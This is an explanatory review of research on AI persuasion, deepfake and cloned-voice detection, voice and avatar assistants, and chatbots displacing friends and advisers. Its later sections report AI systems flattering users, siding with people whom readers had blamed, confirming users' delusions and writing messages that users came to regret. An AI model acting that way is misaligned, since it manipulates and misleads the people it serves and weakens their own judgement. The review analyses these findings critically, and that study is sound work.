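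People's loss of knowledge could matter more than their trust in AI. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and estimated that an AI could talk 82% of people out of a right answer if they had been 50% sure of it, and 60% if they had been 90% sure. Among people who were 90% sure of their own answer, the AI was about 17 percentage points more successful when arguing for a true answer than for a false one. Among people who were 50% sure, there was almost no difference. If depending on AI leaves people knowing less about a subject, as some of the learning experiments suggest, they may be less sure of what is true, and so easier to mislead. This is plausible, but these experiments tested only whether people who are less sure are easier to persuade, and they didn't change how sure people were.

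A decline in how much people enjoy thinking would probably matter less. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but a large difference in this trait (one standard deviation) was associated with a difference of only about four percentage points in the AI's success rate.

### Following moral advice

People can't check moral advice against a known answer, so they have to judge it by its source or its reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett tested both. In their first study, 189 people considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 as promised or to a stranger for $300. All the advice came from GPT-4o, but some people read that it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. Participants rated the supposed philosopher as more reliable but followed both advisers equally. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports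 a similar pattern among 6,896 people in 12 countries, who trusted AI less than human advisers but still moved towards its advice.

In the second study, 490 people first asked an AI for advice on problems of their own choosing. The researchers had instructed the AI to give half of them useless advice. When one person asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of a project, it recommended daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant. People who got the useless advice rated the AI as very poor. But when it then gave them sensible-sounding advice on a dilemma, they followed it about as much as people who had seen only good advice. Going by the published margin of error, the earlier bad advice could have reduced the influence of the later advice by at most about a fifth.

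The third study, with 663 people, varied the arguments for taking the $300. One group saw a recommendation to take the money, supported by good arguments. A second saw the same recommendation followed by a neutral description of the dilemma, and a third saw absurd arguments, including a prediction by fortune-telling squirrels. The recommendation worked as well without arguments as with good ones, while the absurd arguments moved people about seven points in the opposite direction.

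Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice that seems good enough, without weighing its reasons. The second study supports this better than the third. No group in the third study answered the question twice without advice, so some people might have become more selfish just by thinking about it again. The neutral description also ended by reminding people that they could get $300, which is itself a reason to be selfish.

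This differs from the slow growth of trust that Barnes describes. People who had watched an AI recommend potted plants trusted it less and said they would be less willing to follow its advice, but they followed it anyway. An assistant may be able to influence someone's decision without years of earning their trust, as long as it doesn't say anything ridiculous.

### Labels, reach and rival arguments

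Knowing that a message comes from AI doesn't seem to make people harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their persuasive effect. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, 94% of the people who talked to an unlabelled AI recognised that it was an AI, yet it still persuaded far more people than the human advisers did.

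A warning about an AI's political bias may reduce its persuasiveness more than an "AI-generated" label does. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports on Americans who read, before discussing economic policy with a chatbot, that its training data might make it lean towards progressive or conservative views. One group also read about OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's political donations. People who thought the AI was biased were harder to persuade. Perceived bias gives people a reason to discount what the AI tells them, which the label doesn't. The warning only helps if somebody knows about the bias and has a reason to reveal it, and it could also make people dismiss accurate information.

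The greatest limit on a persuasive AI may be the difficulty of getting people to talk to it. The participants in these experiments had volunteered, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid theirs about £12 an hour. If a campaign's chatbot moves people by 10 points, but only one voter in 200 will talk to it for 14 minutes, the effect averaged over all voters is 0.05 points. An advertisement that moves viewers by only 0.1 points but reaches 60% of voters has a slightly larger average effect, 0.06 points. Platforms that verify their users could also keep a campaign's chatbots out.

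The people in these experiments also heard only one side. During an election, a voter would also hear from the other party, the news and friends. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that although AI was more persuasive than strangers, it may not be more persuasive than people the voter already trusts. If both parties use equally good AI, much of the effect could cancel out. The companies that supply it would still have an advantage, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

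Companies with popular assistants also have less trouble finding an audience. People already use ChatGPT every week, on subjects they choose, so OpenAI doesn't have to buy advertisements to get their attention. But a user who asks for a recipe hasn't agreed to a 14-minute debate about immigration. The company would have to wait for the user to bring up immigration or work its opinion into shorter answers, which would have room for far fewer than 37 claims.

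## Do voice, images and video increase trust and influence?

Most persuasion experiments so far have used typed text, but many people now talk to AI aloud and watch what it produces. The claim that a voice or a face makes AI more influential could mean several things. Suppose a woman watches a video of a senator taking a bribe and then discusses it aloud with an AI assistant. She may believe that the senator took the money, change her mind about voting for him, come to trust the assistant, or become so attached to it that she would miss it. Each can happen without the others, so a format that makes people more likely to believe something may not change their minds or make them grow attached.

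### Believing a video without changing one's mind

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 7,609 Americans that measured belief and attitude separately. In one, people watched political advertisements, read transcripts of them or got no information. The other used popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. According to MIT News' *Is watching believing?*, people were modestly more likely to believe that something had happened if they saw it on video. Video's advantage over text was only a third as large for changing attitudes and behaviour. David Rand, one of the researchers, explains that someone watching an advertisement for stain remover may believe the stain came out and still not want to buy the product.

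The word "minimal" in the paper's title may understate video's advantage over text. MIT News also reports that the gap between watching and reading was about as large as the gap between reading and getting no information. If so, video had roughly twice the effect of text, and its advantage was small only because text had a small effect too.

The experiments may also have made text look stronger than it usually is. *Video may be more believable than text, but not necessarily more persuasive* (Hendrix, 2021) explains that the transcripts described what was on screen, most of which an ordinary news article leaves out. Participants also had no choice of format. Rand points out that a video may catch the eye of someone scrolling through a news feed when text would not. As an invented example, a video might move each viewer by 1.3 points and an article might move each reader by 1 point. If 30 people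 in 100 watch the video and only 10 read the article, the video has almost four times the total effect.

AI-generated video doesn't seem to be more persuasive than a long text. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), a preprint, compared four ways of presenting a scenario in a survey about foreign policy: an AI-generated video, a long text, the long text with AI-generated images, and a short text. The video was expected to have the strongest effect on people's emotions and policy preferences, but it did about as well as the long text alone and marginally worse than the text with images. All three did better than the short text. The amount of information may therefore matter more than the format, as the experiments on text persuasion also suggest. But the video only illustrated a survey scenario, so the result may not apply to forged videos passed off as news, which use video's main strength, making people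 believe that something happened.

### Spotting synthetic faces and videos

A fake gains this advantage only if people believe it is real. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) showed 524 people real photographs of faces and synthetic ones from five image generators. Some participants then received training on all five generators, and others learned the flaws of only the one they were tested on. The table shows how often the second group correctly judged whether a single image was real or synthetic. Half the images were real, so guessing would give 50%.

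| Generator | Year | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2020 | 58% | 68% |
| StyleGAN3 | 2021 | 65% | 79% |
| GRAM-HD | 2023 | 70% | 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | 89% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 82% | 94% |

Images from StyleGAN, the oldest generator, were the hardest to spot. Guo and colleagues think this is because images from the two newest generators have an overly polished look that people notice without training, while StyleGAN's flaws are small and local. StyleGAN's images may also have been harder to spot because the real faces came from a collection published with an earlier version of StyleGAN. The researchers didn't select among the generated images, whereas a forger can generate fifty and post the best one. Five months later, 342 of the participants took another test, and their accuracy had not dropped significantly.

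People found recent video harder to judge. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected clips of people speaking in public and generated matching fakes with seven video models released between July 2025 and March 2026. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, recognised 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips. They recognised 70% and 75% of the fakes in two collections made with other techniques, such as face swapping.

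The volunteers called 52.6% of the fake clips fake but only 24% of the real ones, so they could tell some of them apart. With equal numbers of real and fake clips, they would be right about 64% of the time. Shykula and colleagues describe 52.6% as near chance, which is misleading because a person guessing at random would call real clips fake as often as fake ones.

Detection rates also varied widely between generators. The volunteers caught about three-quarters of the fakes made by Grok Imagine and Wan 2.6, but only 25% of those that LTX 2.3 had animated from the first frame of a real video. They called real clips fake almost exactly as often, so they apparently couldn't tell these LTX 2.3 fakes from real footage at all. However, the clips were silent and lasted five seconds. A generator has more chances to make a mistake in a longer clip with sound, and the *International AI Safety Report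 2026* notes that fakes combining video, audio and text appear easier to detect than text or audio alone.

Software didn't reliably do better. On a scale where 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect separation, the best of nine detectors scored 70 on the new clips, and several scored close to 50. Their developers had trained them on much older fakes. When the researchers retrained the best detector on clips from one newer generator, it scored at least 93 on clips from three of the four commercial generators, but only 70 on the fourth. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) found that people consistently outperformed software on video, and that people with more experience of AI made fewer mistakes. But several detectors did fairly well on the LTX clips that fooled the volunteers. People and software seem to miss different fakes, so a platform that used both would catch more than either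 alone.

### Recognising a cloned voice

*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study of voice clones of more than 200 speakers, listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, but correctly identified a recording as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. The 80% figure measures how closely the clones resemble the real voices. The 60% figure is a better guide to how easily a clone could deceive someone, because a mother may think a voice on the phone sounds exactly like her son's and still suspect a machine.

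Other results range widely. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* cites earlier experiments in which listeners were right 72% or 73% of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people who heard 16 excerpts from scam calls did worse than chance. They listened for hesitations, pauses and changes of tone, which current systems can imitate. Clues that used to indicate a human speaker may now mislead people, which could explain the below-chance result.

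Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the synthetic parts of recordings. Participants detected fully synthetic speech at below-chance levels, yet they rated qualities such as clarity and expressiveness differently for real and synthetic speech. They seem to have heard a difference without recognising what it meant. If so, practice with feedback might help, as it did with faces. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested whether AI voices seem more human than real ones, as researchers have reported for AI-generated faces. Voice clones did not yet show this effect.

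Experiments like these may overstate how well people detect fakes in daily life. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), knowing that they may hear a fake affects how well people recognise one, and scammers give no warning. But a mother who gets a call that sounds like her son asking for money can hang up and ring his number, which works however good the clone is.

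People may also be less suspicious of sound than of pictures. In *Sounding Trustworthy* (2025), 150 people rated AI-generated political audio as more trustworthy than AI-generated images or video, and less realistic material made them sceptical. Audio may seem more trustworthy partly because it can't contain visual errors, such as distorted hands or backgrounds.

### Dismissing genuine recordings

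If any recording might be fake, someone caught on camera can claim that real footage is fake. Legal scholars call this the "liar's dividend". A senator filmed taking a bribe only needs enough voters to doubt the video. He doesn't have to produce a fake himself or prove that the video is fake.

The detection experiments suggest that many people would dismiss genuine recordings as fake. The volunteers who watched the silent clips called almost a quarter of the real ones fake, and listeners in the scam-call experiment often thought human voices were artificial. These mistakes matter more outside the laboratory, where most recordings are genuine. If 10 clips in 1,000 are fake, a viewer with the volunteers' error rates would catch about 5 of them and reject about 238 genuine clips. People are probably less suspicious when they don't expect half of what they see to be fake, but they may become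 more suspicious when a video embarrasses a politician they like.

Teaching people to spot fakes can make them worse at recognizing real photographs. When Guo and colleagues trained participants on general flaws in AI-generated images, accuracy on real photographs fell in the tests of three of the five generators. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, overall accuracy on single images dropped from 88% to 81%. Participants who learned the flaws of one generator showed no such drop. But a public campaign would have to use general training, because people scrolling through a news feed don't know which generator might have made a picture.

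A better defence is to rely on evidence outside the recording, such as a second camera, a witness or a bank transfer. That protects people from both fakes and false denials, but checking such evidence takes time, and a false denial made two days before an election may only need to hold up until the vote. It also doesn't help when the recording is the only evidence, as it often is when a bystander films a police officer.

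### Talking to a face

An AI assistant with a face and a voice could influence people without deceiving them about what it is. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested this with 576 Americans. Most of them talked about sustainability for at least five minutes, typing to a chatbot or speaking with one of four animated characters. The researchers told participants that the two celebrity characters were AI simulations. Before and after the conversation, participants chose one product from each of four pairs, such as soap with more or less packaging. The table shows the average change in the number of low-packaging products they chose, and how credible they found the chatbot or character.

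| Partner | Change in choices (out of 4) | Credibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | +0.57 | – |
| Text chatbot | +0.62 | 4.69 |
| Unnamed woman | +0.94 | 4.69 |
| Emma Watson | +0.89 | 5.00 |
| Greta Thunberg | +1.07 | 4.74 |
| Beluga whale | +1.00 | 5.32 |

The fairest comparison is between the text chatbot and the unnamed woman, because both had an ordinary identity and the same facts. After adjusting for people's earlier choices and characteristics, those who spoke to the woman chose 0.40 more low-packaging products than those who used the text chatbot (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.67), or about one extra in every ten choices. The trial can't show whether her face, her voice or speaking aloud made the difference, because the text chatbot involved none of these.

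The trial also kept the text chatbot from doing what worked best for AI in the experiments on text persuasion, which was packing dozens of claims into long messages. The researchers told every partner to keep its turns short, mention the advantage of refills at most once, and give figures only if asked. A text chatbot free to write at length might have matched the woman.

The characters' influence was also limited. The products in each pair had the same price and nobody bought anything, so choosing less packaging cost nothing. When the researchers asked people to pledge part of a bonus to a climate cause, no character made a clear difference. People were also no more willing to share information about the climate. Only the whale clearly improved environmental attitudes compared with having no conversation.

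About two months later, 287 people returned. Those who had talked to the whale still chose 0.66 more low-packaging products than those who had talked to nobody, but the effect of the other characters was no longer clear. The whale didn't significantly outperform the other characters. Some people had also talked to their character again in the meantime, so the difference isn't the lasting effect of a single conversation.

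An earlier study seems to contradict this trial. *Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had 92 people talk for about seven to ten minutes to an AI version of themselves, 30 years older. It appeared as a text chatbot, a clone of their voice or a talking, artificially aged face, while a control group talked to a neutral voice. Ratings of trust and persuasiveness didn't differ significantly between the groups. All three versions made people feel more connected to their future selves than the neutral voice did, with no significant difference between the three.

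With 23 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only very large differences, of about 0.85 standard deviations. The avatar trial, with about 95 people in each group, could detect differences half that size. The text version in the earlier study also included an aged portrait, so it wasn't purely text. A conversation with oneself may already be so personal that a moving face adds little.

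The two studies agree where they overlap, but they also measured different things. Albrecht and colleagues asked people how persuasive they had found the AI, while the avatar trial recorded what people chose. People in the avatar trial rated the unnamed woman and the text chatbot equally credible, at 4.69 out of 7, but still made different choices after talking to her. A company that only surveyed its users could conclude that adding a face did not change its influence. This is one trial with imaginary purchases, but it is a good reason to measure what people do as well as the trust they report.

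### Four weeks of text or voice

Attachment takes longer to develop than a product preference. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people who were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral and professional voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. They also assigned each person to personal conversations, non-personal conversations or conversations on any subject. Everyone used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with much newer models.

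The researchers measured loneliness, how much people socialised, emotional dependence (such as distress at being without the chatbot) and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use). The table compares each voice with text among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time. A negative number means the voice did better than text.

| | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 |
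| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 |

These differences are statistically significant but tiny on the scales used, which ran from 1 to 4 for loneliness and from 1 to 5 for dependence. They shrank among people who used the chatbot for longer each day. In every format, heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, had more problematic use, and socialised less. As use increased, socialising fell and problematic use rose more steeply with the neutral voice than with text.

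The content of the conversations may explain some of this. People revealed more about themselves in text, perhaps because typing is more private than speaking. An automated classifier judged 47% of the text chatbot's messages to be empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. Text may have created more attachment simply because the conversations were more intimate, while heavy users of the neutral voice spent a lot of time with a chatbot that offered little support. But the researchers gave the two voices different instructions, which changed what they said as well as how they sounded. A warm text chatbot and a cold one might have differed as much as the two voices did.

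The comparison at equal use also leaves out the effect of voice on how long people talk. People chose how long to talk, and voice made them talk longer. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that voice lowers dependence by 0.10 for a given amount of use but leads people to talk for two extra minutes, each of which raises dependence by 0.06. Voice users would then be less dependent than people who type for the same amount of time, but 0.02 more dependent overall. To find the overall effect of giving someone a voice assistant, researchers have to compare the groups without adjusting for time.

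It isn't clear that the extra minutes did any harm, though. Someone whose marriage is ending may talk to a chatbot for longer and also become lonelier, whatever the chatbot does. The trial randomly assigned the format but not the amount of use, so it can't show whether longer use made people lonelier. It also had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could be why participants overall became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks.

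The topic of the conversations mattered about as much as the format. At equal levels of use, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavier users, non-personal topics were associated with more dependence. These non-personal conversations resembled ordinary use of an assistant, which suggests that the risk of attachment is not limited to companion chatbots.

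People who heard a voice of the opposite gender were lonelier (by 0.17) and more dependent (by 0.16) at the end of the trial. These differences are larger than any between text and voice. Because the researchers assigned the voices at random, the differences are hard to attribute to the kind of person who would pick such a voice. But they come from an exploratory analysis of many traits, which is likely to produce some false positives, so another trial would have to confirm them.

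The heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, and 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before the trial. The results are therefore weak evidence about someone who talks to an AI companion for three hours every evening.

### When people cannot check what AI sees

People who send an AI system a photograph can usually check its answer by looking at the photograph themselves, but a blind person who photographs a medicine bottle has to trust the AI to know what the label says. If the AI misreads the dose, she will probably accept the error, so her measured over-reliance could be close to 100% even if her judgement is excellent.

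The checking rule introduced earlier still applies, but she needs someone or something else to do the checking. Suppose the AI reads labels correctly 98% of the time and a sighted person would catch 95% of its errors. Asking that person takes 5 units of time and trouble, on the same scale as the harm from a mistake. If a mistake about a medicine would do 1,000 units of harm, asking prevents 19 units on average, so it is worth the trouble. If she only wants to know the colour of a shirt, and a mistake would do 10 units of harm, asking prevents 0.19 units and she should trust the AI. Telling blind users to rely on AI less would be bad advice for the shirt, and it would make them somewhat less independent.

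An easier check is to take a second photograph from another angle. If the AI misread the label because of glare, the new photograph may reveal the error. But if it confuses two similar drug names, it will probably do so again, and the matching answers may make her more confident than she should be. Asking a different company's model would help more, provided the two don't make the same mistakes. Developers can also have the system point out when a label is blurred or half hidden, instead of guessing the rest.

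Sighted people can still miss an AI's mistakes, because seeing something doesn't always mean being able to recognise a wrong answer about it. Someone who points her phone at a fuse box can see every wire and still not know which one is live, and the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions had the mammograms in front of them. Most sighted people can't recognise a wrong answer about many of the things they might ask about, from moles to engine parts.

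A live video assistant, which watches through a camera and talks about what it sees, has these problems as well as those of voice. It would also give its user a lot of feedback, because if it says that her keys are on the table and they aren't, she finds out at once. In the experiments on trust, people were much less willing to follow an AI after learning that it had made mistakes, so visible errors might keep her from trusting the assistant too much. But if it is nearly always right about keys and bus numbers, she may trust it just as much on medical questions, such as whether a mole on her arm is harmless.

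Neither the voice trial nor the avatar trial can show which of these happens. One lasted four weeks and used no camera, and the other involved a few short conversations over about two months. A better test would randomly assign people to text, voice or live video for six months. Researchers could plant harmless errors in the first and last weeks, some about things users can easily see and others about things they can't judge. If live video made people careless, those using it would follow more of the errors they can't judge in the last week than in the first, and the increase would be larger than among people who only typed.

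## Does AI displace friends, advisers and therapists?

Most of the available figures measure how much people use AI, so they can't show how often it replaces a person. Someone who talks to an AI companion for an hour every evening may have stopped phoning her sister, or she may have stopped watching television. AI has replaced a person only if she stopped phoning her sister, but the company would record the same hour of use either way.

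### Who uses AI for company and advice

About 12% of American teenagers seek emotional support from chatbots, according to Gülen (2026). Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, cite a survey in which 30% of teenagers said they talked to AI instead of real people for "serious conversations". In another survey, nearly half of respondents under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice. The 30% figure comes closest to measuring replacement, but it may include teenagers who would otherwise have told nobody, such as one who asks AI about something she is too embarrassed to tell her mother.

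Companion apps also have large audiences. Replika claims more than 42 million users, and Character.AI reportedly has 20 million a month, more than half of them under 24, according to Singapore Management University. Replika's figure may include people who tried the app only once.

Most conversations with general assistants are not about personal matters. In a sample of conversations with Claude from December 2025, Anthropic classed about 40% as software development and less than 8% as relationships and lifestyle. Only about 1% showed any sign of attachment to the AI, and most of those signs were mild. These figures are compatible with the surveys, because the surveys count people rather than conversations. If 100 people each have 20 conversations a month, and 30 of those people bring up a personal problem in one conversation, then 30% of the people have confided in AI but only 1.5% of the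 conversations are personal.

In a study described by Harvard D3, users of the AI companion Replika felt closer to it than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general assistant ranked it below their human relationships. People who felt nothing for Replika had probably stopped using it, so the study can't show what happens to a typical person who downloads it. It also can't show whether users' friends had drifted away before or after they signed up.

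How much someone uses AI is also a poor guide to whether it has replaced other people in their life. As *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out, two people may use a chatbot equally often, one for casual enjoyment and the other as a main way of coping with distress. Replacement is especially hard to establish for therapists, because someone on a waiting list for therapy has no therapist for AI to replace.

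### What 1.5 million conversations contain

The most detailed evidence on how people use AI in personal matters comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The earlier paper was about whole societies, while this one is about a single person in a particular situation. A person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. One example in the paper is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could distort their beliefs by convincing them that the forest is degraded scrubland, or distort their value judgement by pressing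 them to put the economy first when they care more about the forest. Or they might be short of time and have the AI write their public comment, which then fails to express their view.

A transcript rarely shows someone's values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. One model filtered out conversations where distortion was unlikely, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for distortion in the rest from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, "severe" meant, for example, that Claude had confirmed a delusion. For value judgements, it meant that the user systematically left moral questions to Claude, and for actions, that the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life. If the potential was moderate or severe, the model also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as regret about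 a message.

| Distortion of | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Conversations about personal subjects carried a much higher risk of distortion than those about technical ones. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion (Anthropic's chart shows about 9.5%), compared with less than 1% of those about software.

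Rates as low as those in the table are hard to measure accurately. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that counts a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" as agreement. The model rated about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations as having severe potential for distorted beliefs. If it wrongly gave that label to one conversation in 2,000, about 750 of the 1,140 would be errors. The filter also missed some real cases. Sharma and colleagues present their results as a broad picture, not as precise estimates.

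Claude mostly agreed with false beliefs that users already suspected were true, most commonly about what another person was thinking, and seldom invented them. Some users took technical glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". Others asked whether they had behaved badly or whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude gave a verdict. Users who relied on Claude to act for them usually had it write complete messages. In one group of conversations, it wrote romantic messages in full and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Users generally asked for this kind of help and rarely objected to what they got.

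Roughly 720 conversations about beliefs and 270 about actions showed signs that a distortion had happened. In one set of about 50, people who had come to believe in conspiracies and similar ideas seemed to act on them, for example by ending relationships or preparing public announcements. Most kept their beliefs. In another set of about 50, people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had written or coached them on. They often regretted it at once, and some wrote, "It wasn't me."

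These cases are worrying, but the transcripts can't show what would have happened without Claude. Someone who already thought his girlfriend was spying on him might have left her anyway, and people also regret messages they wrote themselves.

The lack of evidence for distorted value judgements is not very reassuring, because a case counted only if the user realised that a judgement was not her own and told Claude so in the same conversation. Someone who left her husband because an AI called him toxic might not question that judgement for years, if ever. A separate analysis of user-rated conversations apparently did flag some cases, because the researchers report how users rated them.

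Seeing only one conversation at a time is an even greater problem when studying displacement. The researchers couldn't tell whether someone who asked Claude about her marriage had also asked her friends. In conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence on AI, most users seemed to have some human support, but for about a quarter it was absent, estranged or rejected. Those users may have turned to AI because they already lacked support, or AI may have displaced other people in their lives.

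In the analysis of more than 500,000 rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose from late 2024 to late 2025. This may be because Claude changed, because different people gave ratings, or because those people became more willing to discuss personal problems. Anthropic says flattery declined from one generation of its models to the next, so a more flattering Claude is probably not the main explanation.

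### Advice that takes the user's side

Good friends sometimes tell people they are wrong. Cheng and colleagues tested whether AI does too. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was to blame. Readers had blamed the writer in every post, but in 51% of cases the models responded that the writer was not at fault.

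The human standard here is strict. The researchers chose posts where the vote had gone against the writer, so the human approval rate was zero by design. The human responses also came from Reddit users and professional advice columnists, who have less reason than a friend to be kind.

Two experiments then measured how flattery affects people. In the first, 804 participants read about a quarrel and imagined being the person most people thought was wrong. They then read a reply from an AI that either took their side or didn't. In the second, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with the flattering AI than with the non-flattering one, on scales from 1 to 7.

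| | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The flattering AI reduced people's willingness to apologise or otherwise make amends by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second, perhaps partly because it was less likely to mention the other person's point of view. When Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science*, they reported three experiments with 2,405 people, in which even one conversation with a flattering AI reduced willingness to make amends.

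Neither of the first two experiments had a group that thought about the quarrel without AI, so the flattering AI may have made people less willing to apologise, or the other AI may have made them more willing. In the second experiment, only the participant knew what had happened. Some participants may not have owed anyone an apology, and the flattering AI could have been right about them. The researchers also recorded what people said they would do, not whether they did it.

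People rated answers from the AI that took their side 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. This is the most plausible way for AI to displace human advisers, because someone may stop asking a friend who criticises her if a chatbot doesn't. The experiments don't show that this happens, because they compared two AIs with each other and not with a friend, who might also have flattered her.

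Claude's users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. This higher approval disappeared when users later showed signs of regretting what they had done, but those who had adopted false beliefs remained satisfied. Training on such ratings could therefore make AI more flattering, as Barnes feared. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers. So training can avoid this effect, but standard training doesn't seem to remove the problem.

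### Companions and loneliness

AI companions look helpful in short experiments. *Do AI Companions Make Loneliness Worse?* (Moen, 2026), a review published by an app company, reports that a brief session with a companion reduces loneliness about as much as talking to another person. That could matter a great deal to someone who is miserable in the middle of the night. But a person can feel better after each session and still be just as lonely a year later.

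Moen also describes a study that followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. People who used social chatbots more tended to become lonelier, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. Loneliness and chatbot use could each increase the other, or something else, such as a divorce, could increase both.

Trials that randomly assign people to use AI avoid this problem. Sharma and colleagues cite two trials of sustained use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily followed AI's personal advice but were no better off for it. These findings don't support companies that sell AI companions as a cure for loneliness, but a lack of benefit isn't evidence of harm. The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI had no group without a chatbot, so it can't compare using one with not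 using one.

Averages may also hide people who respond badly. According to *When the market asks no price*, 23.4% of participants in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues came to want the AI more while liking it less. Researchers regard this pattern as a sign that dependence is forming, because enjoyment no longer explains why the person comes back, but it is still well short of a disorder. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026), in *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, surveyed 277 users of AI companions and argue that age and attachment style, meaning how secure someone feels in close relationships, affect the way lonely people become intimate with AI.

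A paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* that attracted attention in August 2026 found a correlation between confiding in an AI companion and lower well-being, especially among people with few human ties. The correlation doesn't show that confiding lowers well-being, because unhappy people have more to confide. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding from this finding that confiding, which normally brings people closer, has the opposite effect when the listener is an AI.

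Researchers could measure displacement directly by giving an AI companion to half of a group of lonely people and recording how much time everyone spends with other people over a year. If those with the companion used it for five hours a week and saw friends for nine, while the others saw friends for ten, one of the five hours with the AI would have replaced human company and the other four would have been extra. An hour with a close friend may do more good than five with a chatbot, so researchers could also use the trial to test whether losing that hour mattered.

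### Whether people become addicted

Two studies from 2026 used Reddit posts to examine people who feel they can't stop using AI. One of them, *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues), analysed 334 posts by people who said they were addicted to chatbots or feared they were becoming so. Some were absorbed in role-playing stories, the most common type according to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*. Others treated a chatbot as a friend, therapist or lover, and a third group asked it one question after another for hours.

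The distinction is useful because different things helped different users. Cohen reports in *How AI chatbots keep you coming back for more* that role-players often did better when they took up writing, drawing or gaming, while people attached to a companion did better when they put effort into human relationships. Someone who stays up late asking a chatbot about history may not be lonely, so telling her to see more of her friends might not help.

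The other study, by researchers at Drexel University, covers 318 posts about Character.AI by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. The platform allowed users as young as 13 at the time. Cohen reports in *Rising dependence on AI chatbots sparks concern among teens* that in 18.9% of the posts the writer expressed frustration with their own use, in 13.5% they described an emotional attachment to a bot, and in 4.7% they had deleted the app and then reinstalled it. One teenager reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, or almost 13 hours a day.

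Neither study can show how common these problems are. Shen and colleagues started with 794 posts and kept only those that described an experience of addiction, according to Flash's *Η χρήση τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προκαλεί εθισμό*. The 18.9% in the other study is a share of posts, not of teenage users, and contented users have little reason to post about their habits. Character.AI has 20 million monthly users, or about 63,000 for each of the 318 posts, and for every teenager who posted there could be thousands with the same problem or hardly any.

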